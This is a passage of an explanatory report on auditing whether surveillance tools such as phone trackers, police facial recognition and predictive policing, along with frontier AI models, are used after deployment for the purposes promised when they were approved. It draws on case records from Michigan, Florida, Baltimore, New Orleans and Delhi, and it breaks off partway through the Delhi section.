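# Auditing the promised uses of surveillance tools and frontier AI after deployment

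## What does it mean to audit a promised use?

In 2006 the Michigan State Police bought equipment for tracking mobile phones and justified the purchase as "vital to the war on terrorism". In 2014 the force used such equipment in 128 investigations, none of them into terrorism, according to *Police Citing “Terrorism” to Buy Stingrays Used Only For Ordinary Crimes* (2015), an article by the ACLU, a US civil-liberties group that had obtained the police records.

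An audit of a promised use checks whether people are using a tool, once it is in service, for the purposes for which it was approved. The auditor may be a regulator, an inspector general, a city council or a journalist with a records request. The tool may be surveillance equipment or a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The auditor needs a record of how the tool was used and a promise specific enough to compare with that record.

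### Promises, uses and records

A promised use is a use named as a reason for having a tool by someone who sought, sold or approved it. The actual use is what people then did with the tool, as shown by logs, case files or other records. Some promises cover more uses than others. In its 2015 policy on phone trackers, the US Department of Justice listed catching fugitives, complex narcotics investigations and rescuing kidnapped children as purposes, so using a tracker in a drug case matches what it promised. If a police force has named only terrorism, the same use is a mismatch.

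Rescuing a kidnapped child is also a sympathetic use case, a promised use that almost nobody would oppose. Delhi Police first obtained facial recognition for a similar purpose, tracing missing children, following a 2018 direction of the Delhi High Court. By 2020 they acknowledged using it for police investigations in general. Tripathi and Jain report in *Delhi Police’s use of facial recognition technology* that these investigations came to include riot cases.

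Tripathi and Jain, who work for a digital-rights organisation, call the Delhi case function creep, the spread of a tool from its original purpose to others that nobody openly decided on. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it more formally as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. The change is imperceptible because each step looks like a small extension of the last, and people notice only later that the tool has become a different kind of tool. Koops points out that the term is pejorative, but whether the change is wrong is a separate dispute.

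Purpose limitation is the legal rule that restricts how an organisation may reuse data or powers granted for a particular purpose. The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party's *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013) sets out the rule's two parts in European data protection law. An organisation must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate" purposes, and it must not process them further in a way incompatible with those purposes. Whether a new purpose is compatible depends on how close it is to the old one, what the people concerned would reasonably expect, how sensitive the data are and what safeguards exist. The Working Party, an advisory body to the EU, wanted this flexibility because data already gathered may prove useful for something nobody specified. The rule in this form governs personal data, whereas a promise to a council usually concerns a tool, so a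 police force can comply with data protection law and still do something quite unlike what it told the council.

A use log is a record of each use of a tool, ideally with the user, date, stated purpose and result. Official records can hold much less. Under the Department of Justice policy, each field office reports three yearly totals for phone trackers: all deployments, deployments at the request of other agencies, and emergency deployments. An auditor couldn't work out from these totals how often a tracker helped to find a kidnapped child. The emergency total comes closest, but the policy also counts the hot pursuit of a fleeing felon and the imminent destruction of evidence as emergencies. Some use is also never logged, so an auditor can't find it in the records.

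### How the three technologies work

The phone trackers in Michigan were cell-site simulators, often called Stingrays after one model. The device imitates a phone mast, and nearby phones treat it as the best one to connect to and send it their identifying numbers. If the operators already know the number of the phone they want, the device picks out that phone and measures the strength and general direction of its signal, which they use to find it. If they know the suspect but not the phone, they collect the numbers of phones around the suspect, sometimes at several places, and work out which one is the suspect's. Bystanders' phones also send their numbers and may briefly lose service. The Department of Justice says its own simulators do not collect the contents of calls or messages, or any files on the phone. Local police gave their own reasons for buying the devices, and in Tacoma, Washington,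 they cited improvised bombs, according to the ACLU.

Facial recognition software finds a face in an image, turns its features into a numerical template and scores how similar that template is to others on file. A 2026 briefing from POST, the UK Parliament's science office, describes the two main forms. Retrospective facial recognition compares a stored picture of an unknown person, such as one from a security camera, with a database of known faces, such as Britain's Police National Database, which holds more than 16.5 million facial records. The software lists the closest matches, and an operator checks them before an investigator sees any. Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist. If a score clears a threshold (0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 in some police systems), the software alerts officers nearby, who decide what to do.

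The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, explains the purposes of facial recognition in its factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). According to the factsheet, retrospective searches help to identify suspects, and sometimes missing or dead people, while live cameras help police to find people they need to locate quickly. Its examples of live camera use include a missing 14-year-old girl at risk of sexual exploitation, whom South Wales Police found, and a man wanted for two rapes. They also include four people in Suffolk whom police arrested for failing to appear in court.

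Predictive policing is software that forecasts where crime will happen or who will be involved in it. *Predictive Policing* (Perry, McInnis and colleagues, 2013), a guide for police agencies, sorts the methods by what they predict: crimes, offenders, the identity of a perpetrator, or victims. One early place-based tool borrowed from earthquake research. Certain property crimes seem to set off "aftershocks" close by and soon after, so the software used reports of recent incidents to mark 500-by-500-foot squares where the risk had risen. Police then patrolled the squares or parked a car there to deter offenders. Person-based tools score individuals instead. Chicago's Strategic Subject List used criminal records, affiliations and police contacts to pick out people likely to shoot someone or be shot, while Operation LASER in Los Angeles gave people points for factors such as gang affiliation.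 Officers in both cities had wide discretion over what to do with the names, according to *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2024), the summary of a workshop held by the US National Academies.

In the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), the law professor Andrew Ferguson recalls that supporters presented the place-based tools as objective and data-driven, a way to manage officers better and to answer complaints about racial injustice. Unlike Michigan's promise, this one concerns results, less crime and fairer policing, more than a kind of case. An auditor who confirmed only that officers had patrolled the squares would have learned very little about whether the promise was kept.

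### Four questions

An auditor who has a promise and a log can ask four questions. Did the promised use happen? What share of all use did it make up? Did it produce the promised benefit? What else did people use the tool for, and did they stay within the limits?

One well-documented case is enough to establish that a promised use happened. The case of the girl in South Wales establishes this for the use of live facial recognition to find missing children. Showing that a promised use never happened is harder, because when an auditor finds no case in a log with little detail, one may have occurred without being recorded.

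The use share is the fraction of all recorded uses that falls within a given purpose. Calculating it requires the total number of uses, which success stories leave out. The auditor must also decide what counts as a single use. According to POST, live cameras scanned 4.6 million faces in England and Wales in 2024, and the share devoted to missing children will look very different depending on whether the auditor counts faces, alerts or days a van was deployed. A low share doesn't prove that a tool has failed. A coastguard helicopter that saves one crew a year may well be worth its cost. But a low share does mean that most of the tool's recorded uses were for other purposes, which the people who approved it may or may not have wanted.

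Benefit is the hardest to establish. The realised benefit of a use is the good it produced beyond what would have happened without the tool, so a result alone doesn't show it. If a camera found a man on Tuesday, and detectives would have found him later that week by knocking on his mother's door, the benefit was finding him a few days sooner. The answer depends heavily on the baseline. The criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe, defending predictive policing at the workshop, argued that "the comparison point is not no policing". Without the software, a sergeant would still send extra officers somewhere on a hunch, so the fair test is whether the software does better than the sergeant. For facial recognition in Britain, this question was still open in December 2025, when a Home Office evaluation of its effect on crime was under way.

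To answer the question about other uses, an auditor lists the purposes other than the promised one, some of which may be good, and then checks the uses against whatever rules came with the approval. For federal agents using a cell-site simulator, those rules include getting a search warrant in most cases and deleting all data at least once a day when they are tracking a known phone.

An invented case shows how the answers can differ. Suppose a county buys a drone with a heat camera to find lost hikers, and the council permits flights for searches and for the pursuit of suspects. In the first year the sheriff's office logs 400 flights. Eight are searches for hikers, and in three of those the drone finds someone whom the ground teams would probably not have reached before dark. Another 300 are pursuits, and the other 92 are flights over street festivals, which the council never permitted. The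 promised use happened and did real good, but it made up only 2% of flights, and the office broke its limits 92 times. The next county flies an identical drone 60 times, always to search for hikers, but never finds anyone before the ground teams do. Its use share is 100% and it stays within its limits, but its realised benefit is zero. Both sheriffs could truthfully say that they use the drone to look for lost hikers, despite these differences in use, compliance and benefit.

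### Tests, inquiries and audits

Testing before release checks whether a tool can do a job. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the live facial recognition software that the police in London and South Wales use and found an 89% chance that it would identify a person on the watchlist. That figure doesn't show who is on the list or why. Research on predictive policing consists mostly of this sort of test. Youngsub Lee of University College London told the National Academies workshop that he and his colleagues had reviewed 161 studies of place-based systems. Only six were randomised trials in the field. The other 155 used past data and mainly measured how accurate the forecasts were, but a forecast can prevent crime only if officers act on it.

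Some of the material needed to audit the promised uses of AI models already exists. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that risk-management standards ask organisations to state a system's intended use at the outset. Some developers also publish intended uses in documents called model cards, though the practice is uneven. These statements set the scope of a risk assessment, and an auditor would have to return to them later to check whether the stated uses happened. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, comes closer to this kind of audit. It argues that tests in controlled settings cannot account for the dynamics of real use, and it makes the case for post-deployment monitoring, the collection of information on how an AI system behaves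 after release. It divides this monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Compliance monitoring might detect a breach of the limits on use, and the large-scale impacts category goes some way towards covering benefits. But no category is devoted to whether the uses named at release took place, and the report leaves the measurement of adoption outside its scope.

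An inquiry into a single abuse, unlike an audit, starts from a person who was harmed or a rule that somebody broke. In January 2026 British police wrongfully arrested an Asian man in a case that, POST reports, involved retrospective facial recognition. An inquiry can establish what went wrong for him, but not what police were looking for in their other searches, which numbered 252,798 in 2024. A tool's actual use can also differ from its promised use without any abuse. AP's *Michigan State Police uses cell phone tracking devices to investigate crimes* (2015) lists burglary and fraud among the Michigan cases, and investigating those offences is ordinary police work.

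### Why the comparison matters

Audits of promised uses matter because people's approval depends on the use they have in mind. The Home Office surveyed 3,920 people in England and Wales about facial recognition in January 2025 and published the results in *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025). Of the respondents, 306 said the police should never use live facial recognition to find criminal suspects. But when asked about particular offences, 54% of the 306 accepted it for murder and 52% for terrorism. Only 30% rejected it for every offence listed.

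Anyone who wants approval for a tool therefore has good reason to lead with murder, terrorism or a missing child, and can do so without lying. The tool may really be used in such cases, but only rarely, while most of its uses involve theft and missed court dates.

The public might still have accepted the ordinary uses. Most respondents also accepted live facial recognition for fraud and antisocial behaviour, and nearly as many accepted it at least sometimes for finding suspects (88%) as for finding vulnerable people (91%). Location made a much bigger difference. A council that approved live cameras with airports in mind, and later found them on residential streets, would have gone from a use that 81% of respondents accepted to one that 37% did.

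## What were cell-site simulators used for?

Police in Michigan, Tallahassee and Baltimore have disclosed more about their use of cell-site simulators than many other American forces have, in response to records requests and in court testimony. All three used the devices mostly for ordinary crime. The promises made beforehand are much clearer in Michigan than in the other two places, so similar patterns of use don't show the same mismatch between promised and actual use in all three.

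### Michigan

In 2006 the Michigan State Police spent more than $200,000 on a Stingray, a Kingfish (a handheld model) and related equipment. A Department of Homeland Security grant covered the cost. The police justified the purchase in a document that the ACLU obtained in 2015, writing that the equipment would let them "track the physical location of a suspected terrorist" who was using a phone in an operation.

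Published figures show that the force used its simulators in 128 investigations in 2014. Of these, 42 concerned homicides, 30 burglaries and robberies, 12 assaults and 11 missing persons. The remaining 33 included drug crimes, fraud and obstructing the police. The figures list no terrorism cases, but that is weaker evidence than it seems if Michigan had hardly any that year. The searches for missing people, about 9% of the total, are also a sympathetic use, though a different one from the 2006 example of a suspected terrorist. The figures give only the type of case, so they don't show how many of the missing people the police found.

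The promise and the breakdown are not perfectly comparable. They are eight years apart, so the 2014 figures would not include a terrorism investigation from, say, 2009. The force also used seized assets to spend another $593,450 in 2013 on upgrades and new equipment, including a more powerful simulator called a HailStorm. Some of the 2014 investigations may well have relied on equipment that the Homeland Security grant hadn't paid for.

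Hardly anyone outside government could have held the state police to their promise in the meantime. In a 2006 memo, the police set aside the usual transparency rules for large contracts, arguing that it would be "bad policy" to disclose what kind of equipment they wanted. The ACLU learned of the purchases from a state board's agendas, which listed them as a "Cellular Tracking System" and unspecified "Surveillance Equipment". The public therefore learned of the promise nine years late, when it also learned how the police had used the device.

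### Tallahassee and the rest of Florida

The Tallahassee police borrowed their simulators from the Florida Department of Law Enforcement, which had spent more than $3 million on such equipment since 2008 and shared it with at least 11 local and regional agencies. In May 2014 the state agency counted 1,835 uses. These figures come from records that the ACLU of Florida requested from three dozen police and sheriffs' departments.

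The Tallahassee police department supplied the fullest list, covering more than 250 investigations between September 2007 and February 2014. Nearly a third were for robbery, burglary or theft. Searches for wanted persons were the next largest group, and no investigation concerned national security. The department also let other forces use the equipment, and at least five of those uses were in Georgia.

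The ACLU of Florida contrasts this list with the homeland security grounds that police often give for buying simulators. That description fits Michigan, but it is a generalisation about police forces, and Tallahassee hadn't bought the device. The manufacturer, Harris Corporation, made a more specific promise. It needed authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, to sell its simulators. According to a letter that the ACLU later sent to the FCC, a Harris representative emailed the regulator in June 2010 to say that the purpose of the application was "only" to let state and local police use the equipment in emergencies.

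The ACLU of Northern California compared this email with Tallahassee's records and found that emergencies accounted for 29% of nearly 200 cases since 2007. (The department's list has 250 cases, so the two counts must cover different sets.) Emergency use was common, so an auditor who checked just whether it had happened would have passed the device. But Harris had told the regulator that the use was "only" for emergencies, and about seven in ten of the cases were not emergencies. Michigan's statement about tracking a suspected terrorist, as quoted, contains no such limit. The mismatch in Tallahassee counts mainly against Harris, because the officers who used the simulators had made no such promise.

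Other Florida forces kept looser records. The sheriff's office in Orange County reported 558 investigations between 2008 and 2014 in which simulators "may have been used", so the figure doesn't establish how many uses there were. Miami-Dade police reported 59 closed criminal cases in one year. They first bought a simulator in 2003 to watch protesters at a trade conference, according to a document the ACLU of Florida found online. None of the departments that answered the ACLU's request produced a policy restricting when officers could use the device, so an auditor would have had no local rules to check the uses against.

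### Baltimore and its neighbours

In April 2015, Baltimore detective Emmanuel Cabreja testified in a carjacking and robbery case that his department had used cell-site simulators about 4,300 times since 2007. He had used them himself between 600 and 800 times in the previous two years (Gillum and Linderman, 2015, *Baltimore police often surveil cellphones amid U.S. secrecy*, Associated Press).

Cabreja testified to 4,300 uses, but that total does not show what the cases were about. Reporters at *USA Today* found out in part by matching a police surveillance log with court files. They identified 837 criminal cases, which ranged from homicides and shootings to petty crime, according to VICE. The Washington Times (2015), citing the same investigation, reported more than 1,900 uses. The larger figure probably counts deployments, and the smaller one prosecutions that the reporters could trace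 in court. Even 1,900 is less than half of Cabreja's total, so the crimes behind most deployments remain unclear. The ACLU reports that none of the thousands of uses in Baltimore was listed as related to terrorism.

It is harder to say what Baltimore's police had promised, because Gillum and Linderman's account contains no purchase justification like Michigan's. The account does mention homeland security, but as a reason for secrecy. In 2014, a judge asked why police had stopped a suspect in a phone-tracking case. A sergeant cited unspecified "homeland security" issues, and the judge threw out the evidence. Baltimore's records are therefore good evidence of how police use a simulator once they have one, but they do little to show that police broke a promise.

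The stated purpose and the actual use are much clearer in Harford County, north-east of the city. In 2011 the sheriff's office bought more than $400,000 of surveillance equipment, including a simulator, with a Homeland Security grant meant to prepare high-risk urban areas for terrorism and other threats. Jesse Bane, the sheriff who approved the purchase, later told Capital News Service that the county had bought the equipment to help with drug enforcement. Officers used it about once a month. By Bane's account, the sheriff's office planned this use from the start and paid for it with a grant meant for something else, so this was not function creep, in which a tool's purpose changes after it is bought.

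### The police defence

Police forces have publicly defended these uses. In Michigan Public's report on the ACLU documents, First Lieutenant Christopher Hawkins of the state police said that officers tracked only phones they already knew about, and that they needed a warrant or court order except in urgent cases such as kidnappings. He said the device had "truly helped" the force save lives. A police spokesman in Montgomery County, Maryland, told Capital News Service that the force used its simulator against the worst offenders and not for minor or property crimes. Baltimore County's police, a separate force from the city's, said the technology was useful for finding missing persons and wanted suspects.

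The law largely allowed the use of simulators in ordinary criminal investigations. Before late 2015, according to Brookings' *ICE acquisition of surveillance technologies accelerates the loss of public trust* (2026), federal agents could get a court order for a simulator by certifying that the information was likely to be relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation. A burglary investigation met that standard as easily as a terrorism investigation. Congress has never passed a law on simulators, so no federal statute confines them to terrorism cases.

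Some of the Maryland forces also have figures to support their use of simulators. Baltimore County's log shows that police located 110 of the 119 people or phones they sought with the device in 2014, and 63 of 72 in 2015. Within a month of installing its simulator, the sheriff's office in Prince George's County had used it five times, in investigations of crimes including attempted murder, carjacking and armed robbery, and had caught four people. The forces haven't shown how many of the suspects they would have caught anyway, but Baltimore County's success rate of about 90% is hard to dismiss.

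Howard County did less well than Baltimore County. Its police had used their equipment at least 129 times since 2011, with at least 27 arrests. Drug investigations were the most common, with 41 cases and one arrest. The comparison is a little unfair, because police in several of the drug cases were trying to find phones to wiretap later, and an arrest might come months afterwards or not at all.

Police in Montgomery County used their cell-site simulator 80 times in the year to March 2016, including 24 times for homicides and three times for kidnappings. They may also use it to find runaway children and missing people with disabilities, but they don't track those searches. They also don't track how often they find the target. The county therefore couldn't tell an auditor how many missing children the device had helped to find, even if that number would be its strongest defence of the device.

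Police also used the simulators in cases involving low-value thefts, including one in Maryland over stolen chicken wings. But a low-value theft is not always a minor crime. Baltimore police tracked Deon Batty to a city bus because he was carrying the phone of a 77-year-old woman who had been robbed at gunpoint the night before. A log that recorded only "stolen phone" would omit the armed robbery and make the search look petty.

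### How the FBI agreements hid uses from judges

Batty's lawyer learned about the simulator shortly before his trial, when she saw the words "target phone" in a police report and looked them up. She had trouble finding out more because Baltimore's police, like dozens of other forces, had signed a non-disclosure agreement with the FBI.

Harris notified the FBI whenever a local police force wanted to buy a simulator, and the FBI then required the force to sign a non-disclosure agreement before the sale, according to the ACLU. The FCC had made the FBI's role a condition of authorising the equipment. Emptywheel's *Why Do All the Stingray NDAs Date to 2011 to 2012?* (2015) points out that most of the agreements made public by April 2015, including those from Baltimore, Tacoma and Erie County in New York, date from 2011 and 2012. Police had been using simulators for years by then, so the agreements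 can't explain all of their earlier silence about the devices.

The full terms became public when the New York Civil Liberties Union won a lawsuit over Erie County's copy. MuckRock's *Full disclosure at last* describes a six-page agreement with eleven conditions. If a force wanted to tell a court anything beyond "the evidentiary results obtained", such as the fact that a suspect was in a particular building, it needed the FBI's written approval for the wording. This rule covered even applications for a warrant to use the simulator. The FBI could also ask for a criminal case to be dismissed if evidence in it might compromise the technology.

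An FBI spokesman told Capital News Service that the agreements were meant to stop criminals from learning how to evade the technology, not to prevent all discussion of the devices, and that the bureau didn't tell local police how to use them. Preventing evasion is a serious reason to keep technical details secret, but it doesn't explain why a judge couldn't know that police had used a simulator at all. Baltimore officers also went further than the spokesman's account would suggest. Cabreja said yes when asked whether the agreement instructed him to withhold evidence from prosecutors and the court, even under an order to produce it. He had also ignored a subpoena to bring the device to court.

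Police in Tallahassee gave the ACLU of Florida sample applications and court orders that they said had authorised their use of simulators. None mentioned the technology. The department also released its full files on 11 investigations in which officers had used the device. In those files, police wrote of "electronic surveillance measures" or "confidential intelligence", and in one they wrote only that a particular investigator arrived and worked out that the phone was on the second floor. Only someone who already knew that this investigator operated the simulator could have understood the entry. Near Sarasota, the US Marshals Service told police to write in court filings that a confidential source had given them the suspect's location.

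Vague wording like this undermines audits as well as trials. To test whether a use log is complete, an auditor would normally sample case files and check that every use of the tool they mention appears in the log. That check fails when the files omit the tool. Police in Pensacola identified five cases in which they had used a simulator, and none of the five files mentions it. If there was a sixth case, the files would not reveal it, so auditors in Florida effectively have to trust the police lists.

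Secrecy also changed how cases ended. At a hearing in Baltimore in November 2014, a police technician cited the FBI agreement and refused to answer questions about the equipment. Judge Barry Williams replied, "You don't have a nondisclosure agreement with the court." Prosecutors withdrew the evidence rather than let the technician answer. In Tallahassee, prosecutors facing an order to reveal details of a simulator offered the defendant a plea deal without jail. A log might list both cases as successful tracking, even though part of the benefit was lost by the time they ended.

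In March 2016 Maryland's second-highest court upheld a decision to throw out evidence that Baltimore police had obtained by using a simulator. Police had used it to find Kerron Andrews, who was accused of attempted murder, under a court order that required less than the probable cause needed for a search warrant. The judges wrote that a non-disclosure agreement that keeps details of such a search from a court "obstructs the court's ability to make the necessary constitutional appraisal". Fortune (2016) reported that Baltimore's public defender was reviewing old cases after the ruling and had identified 200 in which defendants went to prison on evidence that was now open to question.

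### The Homeland Security audit of 2023

In March 2023, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS OIG) issued an audit of cell-site simulator use, *Secret Service and ICE Did Not Always Adhere to Statute and Policies* (OIG-23-17). It examined uses in 2020 and 2021 by the Secret Service and by Homeland Security Investigations, the investigative arm of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

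Accounts of the findings differ on whether the agencies lacked warrants, largely because agents need two kinds of court approval. Department policy requires a search warrant, except in urgent circumstances such as a threat to life. A federal statute separately requires a pen-register order, the kind of court order police have long used to get lists of the numbers a phone calls. Agents still need this order in an emergency, but if they have no time to get it first, they must apply for it within 48 hours of starting to use the simulator.

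In the cases they reviewed, the auditors found that both agencies had obtained the required search warrants but had not always obtained pen-register orders in emergencies. The Record's *Secret Service, ICE carried out illegal stingray surveillance, government watchdog says* quotes both findings and also reports that some surveillance by the ICE unit had no legal authorisation. This is consistent with the warrant finding because agents needed no warrant in an emergency. If they then never applied for the order, no judge ever approved the tracking.

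One Secret Service field office repeatedly used a simulator for a local police force without the required orders. County judges there did not think an emergency order was necessary once the tracking had begun. The number of unauthorised uses is not public, so outsiders cannot calculate how common they were.

The privacy group EPIC (2023) summarised the audit by saying that the agencies had "illegally used cell-site simulators without a court order". This is accurate, but readers could easily mistake it for a finding that the warrants were missing. EPIC also reports that the agencies had misinterpreted the statute and their own policies, and that the ICE unit had deployed the devices without first carrying out a required privacy impact assessment.

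Both agencies accepted the findings. The inspector general made six recommendations, including one to each agency to make sure its agents could tell an urgent circumstance under the policy from an emergency under the statute. DHS OIG lists both of those recommendations as open. The findings show whether agents followed the rules but include no breakdown of the crimes or immigration cases for which agents used the device, so they can't be compared with Michigan's figures.

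### Immigration enforcement and reporting rules

ICE has owned simulators since at least 2008, according to Brookings, but evidence that it uses them to find people for deportation came later. In 2017 The Intercept reported on the use of a simulator in the search for a man named Carcamo-Carranza. A gang task force took part in the search, although his only known encounters with the law were drunk-driving allegations and a hit-and-run crash. Nathan Wessler, an ACLU lawyer, said it was the first use of a simulator in an immigration enforcement operation that he knew of.

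*How ICE Is Using Fake Cell Towers To Spy On People's Phones*, a 2025 *Forbes* article, reports from a newly unsealed warrant that ICE used a simulator to look for a person in Orem, Utah, whom the authorities had ordered to leave the country in 2023. This use arguably resembles the searches for wanted persons on Tallahassee's list much more than the counterterrorism for which Michigan received its grant. ICE spent more than $800,000 in 2025 on vehicles equipped with simulators, according to procurement records cited by Android Authority. Brookings also mentions reports, which it treats as unconfirmed, that agencies including ICE may have used simulators to collect information during protests. None of these sources shows what share of ICE's total simulator use is for immigration.

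A federal reporting law could supply that total, but Congress hasn't passed one. The House Oversight Committee's *Bipartisan Committee Staff Report* (2016) found that agencies' policies on simulators varied and asked for a clear national framework. At the time, the Department of Justice had 310 of the devices and Homeland Security had 124, according to ExecutiveGov. Brookings notes that ten years later, the federal warrant requirement still rests on departmental policy, which the departments can change or disregard. No federal appeals court has decided whether the Constitution requires a warrant.

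By 2016, California, Virginia and Washington had passed laws similar to the federal warrant policy. A warrant rule requires a judge to approve individual uses, but it doesn't by itself produce a public count of them. In 2016, Maryland legislators considered a bill that would have required police forces to report annually and officers to tell the court when they planned to use a simulator, but it died in committee. Baltimore's police have continued to use the technology, and in 2025 they signed a one-year, $920,000 contract for a single simulator, according to Atlas of Surveillance's *Baltimore Police Department*.

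A rare refusal by a judge in Ohio gives some idea of what federal agents now ask for. In an application dated 15 June 2026, they asked to run a simulator for 30 days at five places in Akron, to find which phone appeared at all five and link it to a suspect. The places were near a university, a hospital, shops and restaurants. This Week in Security's *U.S. judge denied feds a month-long warrant to snoop on the phones* (2026) reports that the government had not estimated how many people the search would affect. The judge put the number in the thousands and rejected the application as too broad. Much of the case remains sealed, including the name of the agency, and the number of similar warrants other judges have granted is not publicly known.

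## What was police facial recognition used for?

In 2001, police in Tampa, Florida, deployed live facial recognition in a busy neighbourhood. Around that time, vendors were promising that the technology would stop the next terrorist attack. Stanley (2026) recalls in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* that the ACLU obtained the police logs and found that the cameras had not identified anyone in the police database. The department then admitted that it had stopped using the software months earlier.

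Auditors rarely get such a complete log or such a clear result. Police in New Orleans, Delhi and London have since used facial recognition on a much larger scale. All three forces have released figures, but finding out what those figures leave out takes some work.

### The official record in New Orleans

New Orleans police used facial recognition for years while the city denied it. A local news site, The Lens, revealed the practice in November 2020, and the council banned the technology a month later, according to Verite News. Violent crime then rose, and the police force shrank to its smallest size in decades. The police, the mayor and a coalition of more than a hundred local businesses and groups pressed the council to lift the ban. Jason Williams, who had helped write the ban as a council member before becoming district attorney, said facial recognition "could be an amazing tool". The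 council voted four to two to lift the ban in July 2022.

Supporters had promised that facial recognition would help with violent crime, and the new ordinance limited the police to roughly that use. It allowed searches only in investigations of violent crimes and missing persons, and prohibited using facial recognition as a general tool for tracking people in public. *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*, an article from ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes the procedure. An investigator had to exhaust other ways of identifying a suspect and then ask a supervisor for permission. If the supervisor agreed, the photo went to a state intelligence centre, where several staff members had to agree independently on a match before passing it on. In August 2022 the council also required the police to report data on their searches.

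The council's consultant, AH Datalytics, counted 15 requests from officers between 1 October 2022 and 1 July 2023. Two did not lead to searches, one because officers had identified the suspect by other means and the other, in an identity fraud case, because it fell outside the policy. The other 13 requests produced five possible identities, two of which the consultant listed as "bad matches". In a third case, a homicide, the software suggested a man who had not been in the area at the time, and the police arrested a different man. The last two cases were still open, and the police had not arrested anyone the software had matched.

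The promised use did take place, and the rejection of the fraud request suggests that the limits had some effect. The benefit is much harder to see. Another audit, covering 2023, found 19 requests and only one match that had helped investigators. Several of them said they were reluctant to ask again because the answers came slowly and matches were unlikely. (The two audits overlap by six months, so adding their totals would count some requests twice.)

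Opponents of the 2022 vote felt vindicated. Andrew Tuozzolo, chief of staff to one of them, wrote that some people had called lifting the ban "key" to solving violent crime, and added, "They were wrong." A police spokesperson replied that facial recognition was one of many tools for generating leads and that officers vetted every result. But the data they were arguing over covered only the official searches. By 2023 officers were also receiving facial recognition alerts from a private network, and those alerts did lead to arrests.

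### Project NOLA's alerts

Project NOLA is a non-profit run by Bryan Lagarde, a former New Orleans police officer. It has more than 5,000 cameras across the city, on private buildings and city property. *Project Dystopia*, an analysis for the privacy group EPIC (Agaro, 2025), reports that more than 200 of them can recognise faces. When one of these cameras detected a possible match with the network's watchlist, an app sent the person's name and location to officers' phones. Officers then investigated the person and tried to make an arrest. Project NOLA had no contract with the city, and the public learned of the alerts only when The Washington Post reported on them in May 2025.

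The Post linked the alerts to at least 34 arrests, some for nonviolent crimes. The police had not reported this use to the council, according to *New Orleans police secretly used facial recognition to monitor streets*, a summary of the investigation. The alerts ran for about two years and the consultant's record covers nine months, so their figures are not directly comparable. Even so, anyone relying on the mandatory reports would have concluded that facial recognition in New Orleans was rare and almost useless, when officers were using a second system that produced arrests.

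The number of alerts is unknown because, according to the ACLU, the police kept no records of them. Without that total, an auditor can't work out how many alerts were wrong or how often officers stopped someone and let them go.

It is also unclear why each person was on the watchlist. In Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI facial recognition camera network* (2025), Lagarde said that Project NOLA took names from press releases and social media alerts by the police and other agencies. He told the Post that law enforcement could not add or remove anyone. Michigan Public (2025) reported that by December 2025 he was also tracking people on his own initiative because they seemed to be involved in serious crime. Matthew Wollenweber, a privacy researcher who obtained thousands of pages of police records, told Stanley that staff sometimes looked up the associates of apparent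 gang members on social media and added their pictures too. If these accounts are right, a private citizen was choosing many of the targets, and the police could not have logged the purpose of every search even if they had kept careful records.

Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick said she had been unaware of the live alerts until the issue came to light, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans debates real time facial recognition legislation*. But Lagarde told Fox News that she had earlier assured him the alerts complied with city policy. In April 2025, after a police captain raised the problem and while the Post was seeking records, Kirkpatrick suspended the alerts in the district that includes the French Quarter. She extended the suspension to the whole city a few weeks later.

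Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash* reports that Kirkpatrick herself concluded the alerts had probably broken the rules. The ordinance banned facial recognition as a surveillance tool, and cameras that constantly scan the streets for people on a list are hard to describe as anything else. The police still had an argument that the alerts were legal. The ordinance let them ask a third party for evidence about a specific crime and use facial recognition evidence that somebody volunteered, and an alert that a non-profit sends unasked might count as volunteered.

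The best evidence of a benefit comes from May 2025, when ten men escaped from a New Orleans jail. According to the Metropolitan Crime Commission's *Face Value*, Project NOLA identified two of them in the French Quarter within minutes of the alarm, and the police soon caught both. Automatic alerts to city officers had been suspended by then, but Project NOLA's staff still received them and passed on locations by phone, text and email. During the manhunt, Reason reported Lagarde's account of officers missing an escapee by minutes. His account supports the case for automatic alerts, though he has an interest in making that case.

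### When is a request not a "use"?

Kirkpatrick wanted the city to run its own live system legally, with limits such as a ban on identifying people at protests. The council considered an ordinance to authorise live facial recognition, but Oliver Thomas, a council member who was running for mayor, withdrew it in August 2025. His campaign told Axios that the ordinance needed "further study on impacts" (*New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*, 2025). The 2022 rules therefore stayed in force.

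Wollenweber's records show that officers were still sending Project NOLA photos of suspects in November 2025, seven months after the suspension began. In an email that month, Lagarde told a detective that he expected to be able to switch the network back on for the police soon, and that he had already reactivated the detective's account. In another exchange, an officer asked for footage of a robbery suspect carrying a particular bag before the crime. Stanley reports that the police have used the network in this way to retrace the movements of people already in custody, which goes well beyond finding someone on the run.

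Wollenweber filed a complaint against the officers who had sent photos. The department dismissed it, saying their requests were not a "use" of facial recognition. Stanley calls this reasoning ludicrous, and accepting it would make the reporting duty easy to avoid. Under the official procedure, officers also send photos to an outside body, the state intelligence centre, whose staff run the search. The department counted those requests in its data for the council. It is hard to see why sending a photo to a non-profit should not count as a use too.

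The evidence shows that officers asked for facial recognition searches, but not that the automatic alerts had resumed. In December 2025, Project NOLA restored the police department's remote access to its cameras, but live alerts remained suspended, according to Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended*. Wollenweber has received no police records from after November. Stanley wrote in April 2026 that the practice was probably continuing, but he inferred this from the November emails and the absence of any order to stop.

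### Delhi and the missing children

Delhi's police acquired their facial recognition software in March 2018, following the High Court's direction, to match photos of missing children with photos of children who had been found. Officials said a trial that year recognised nearly 3,000 missing children in four days. That is hard to reconcile with the 2% accuracy the police reported to the High Court in 2018.

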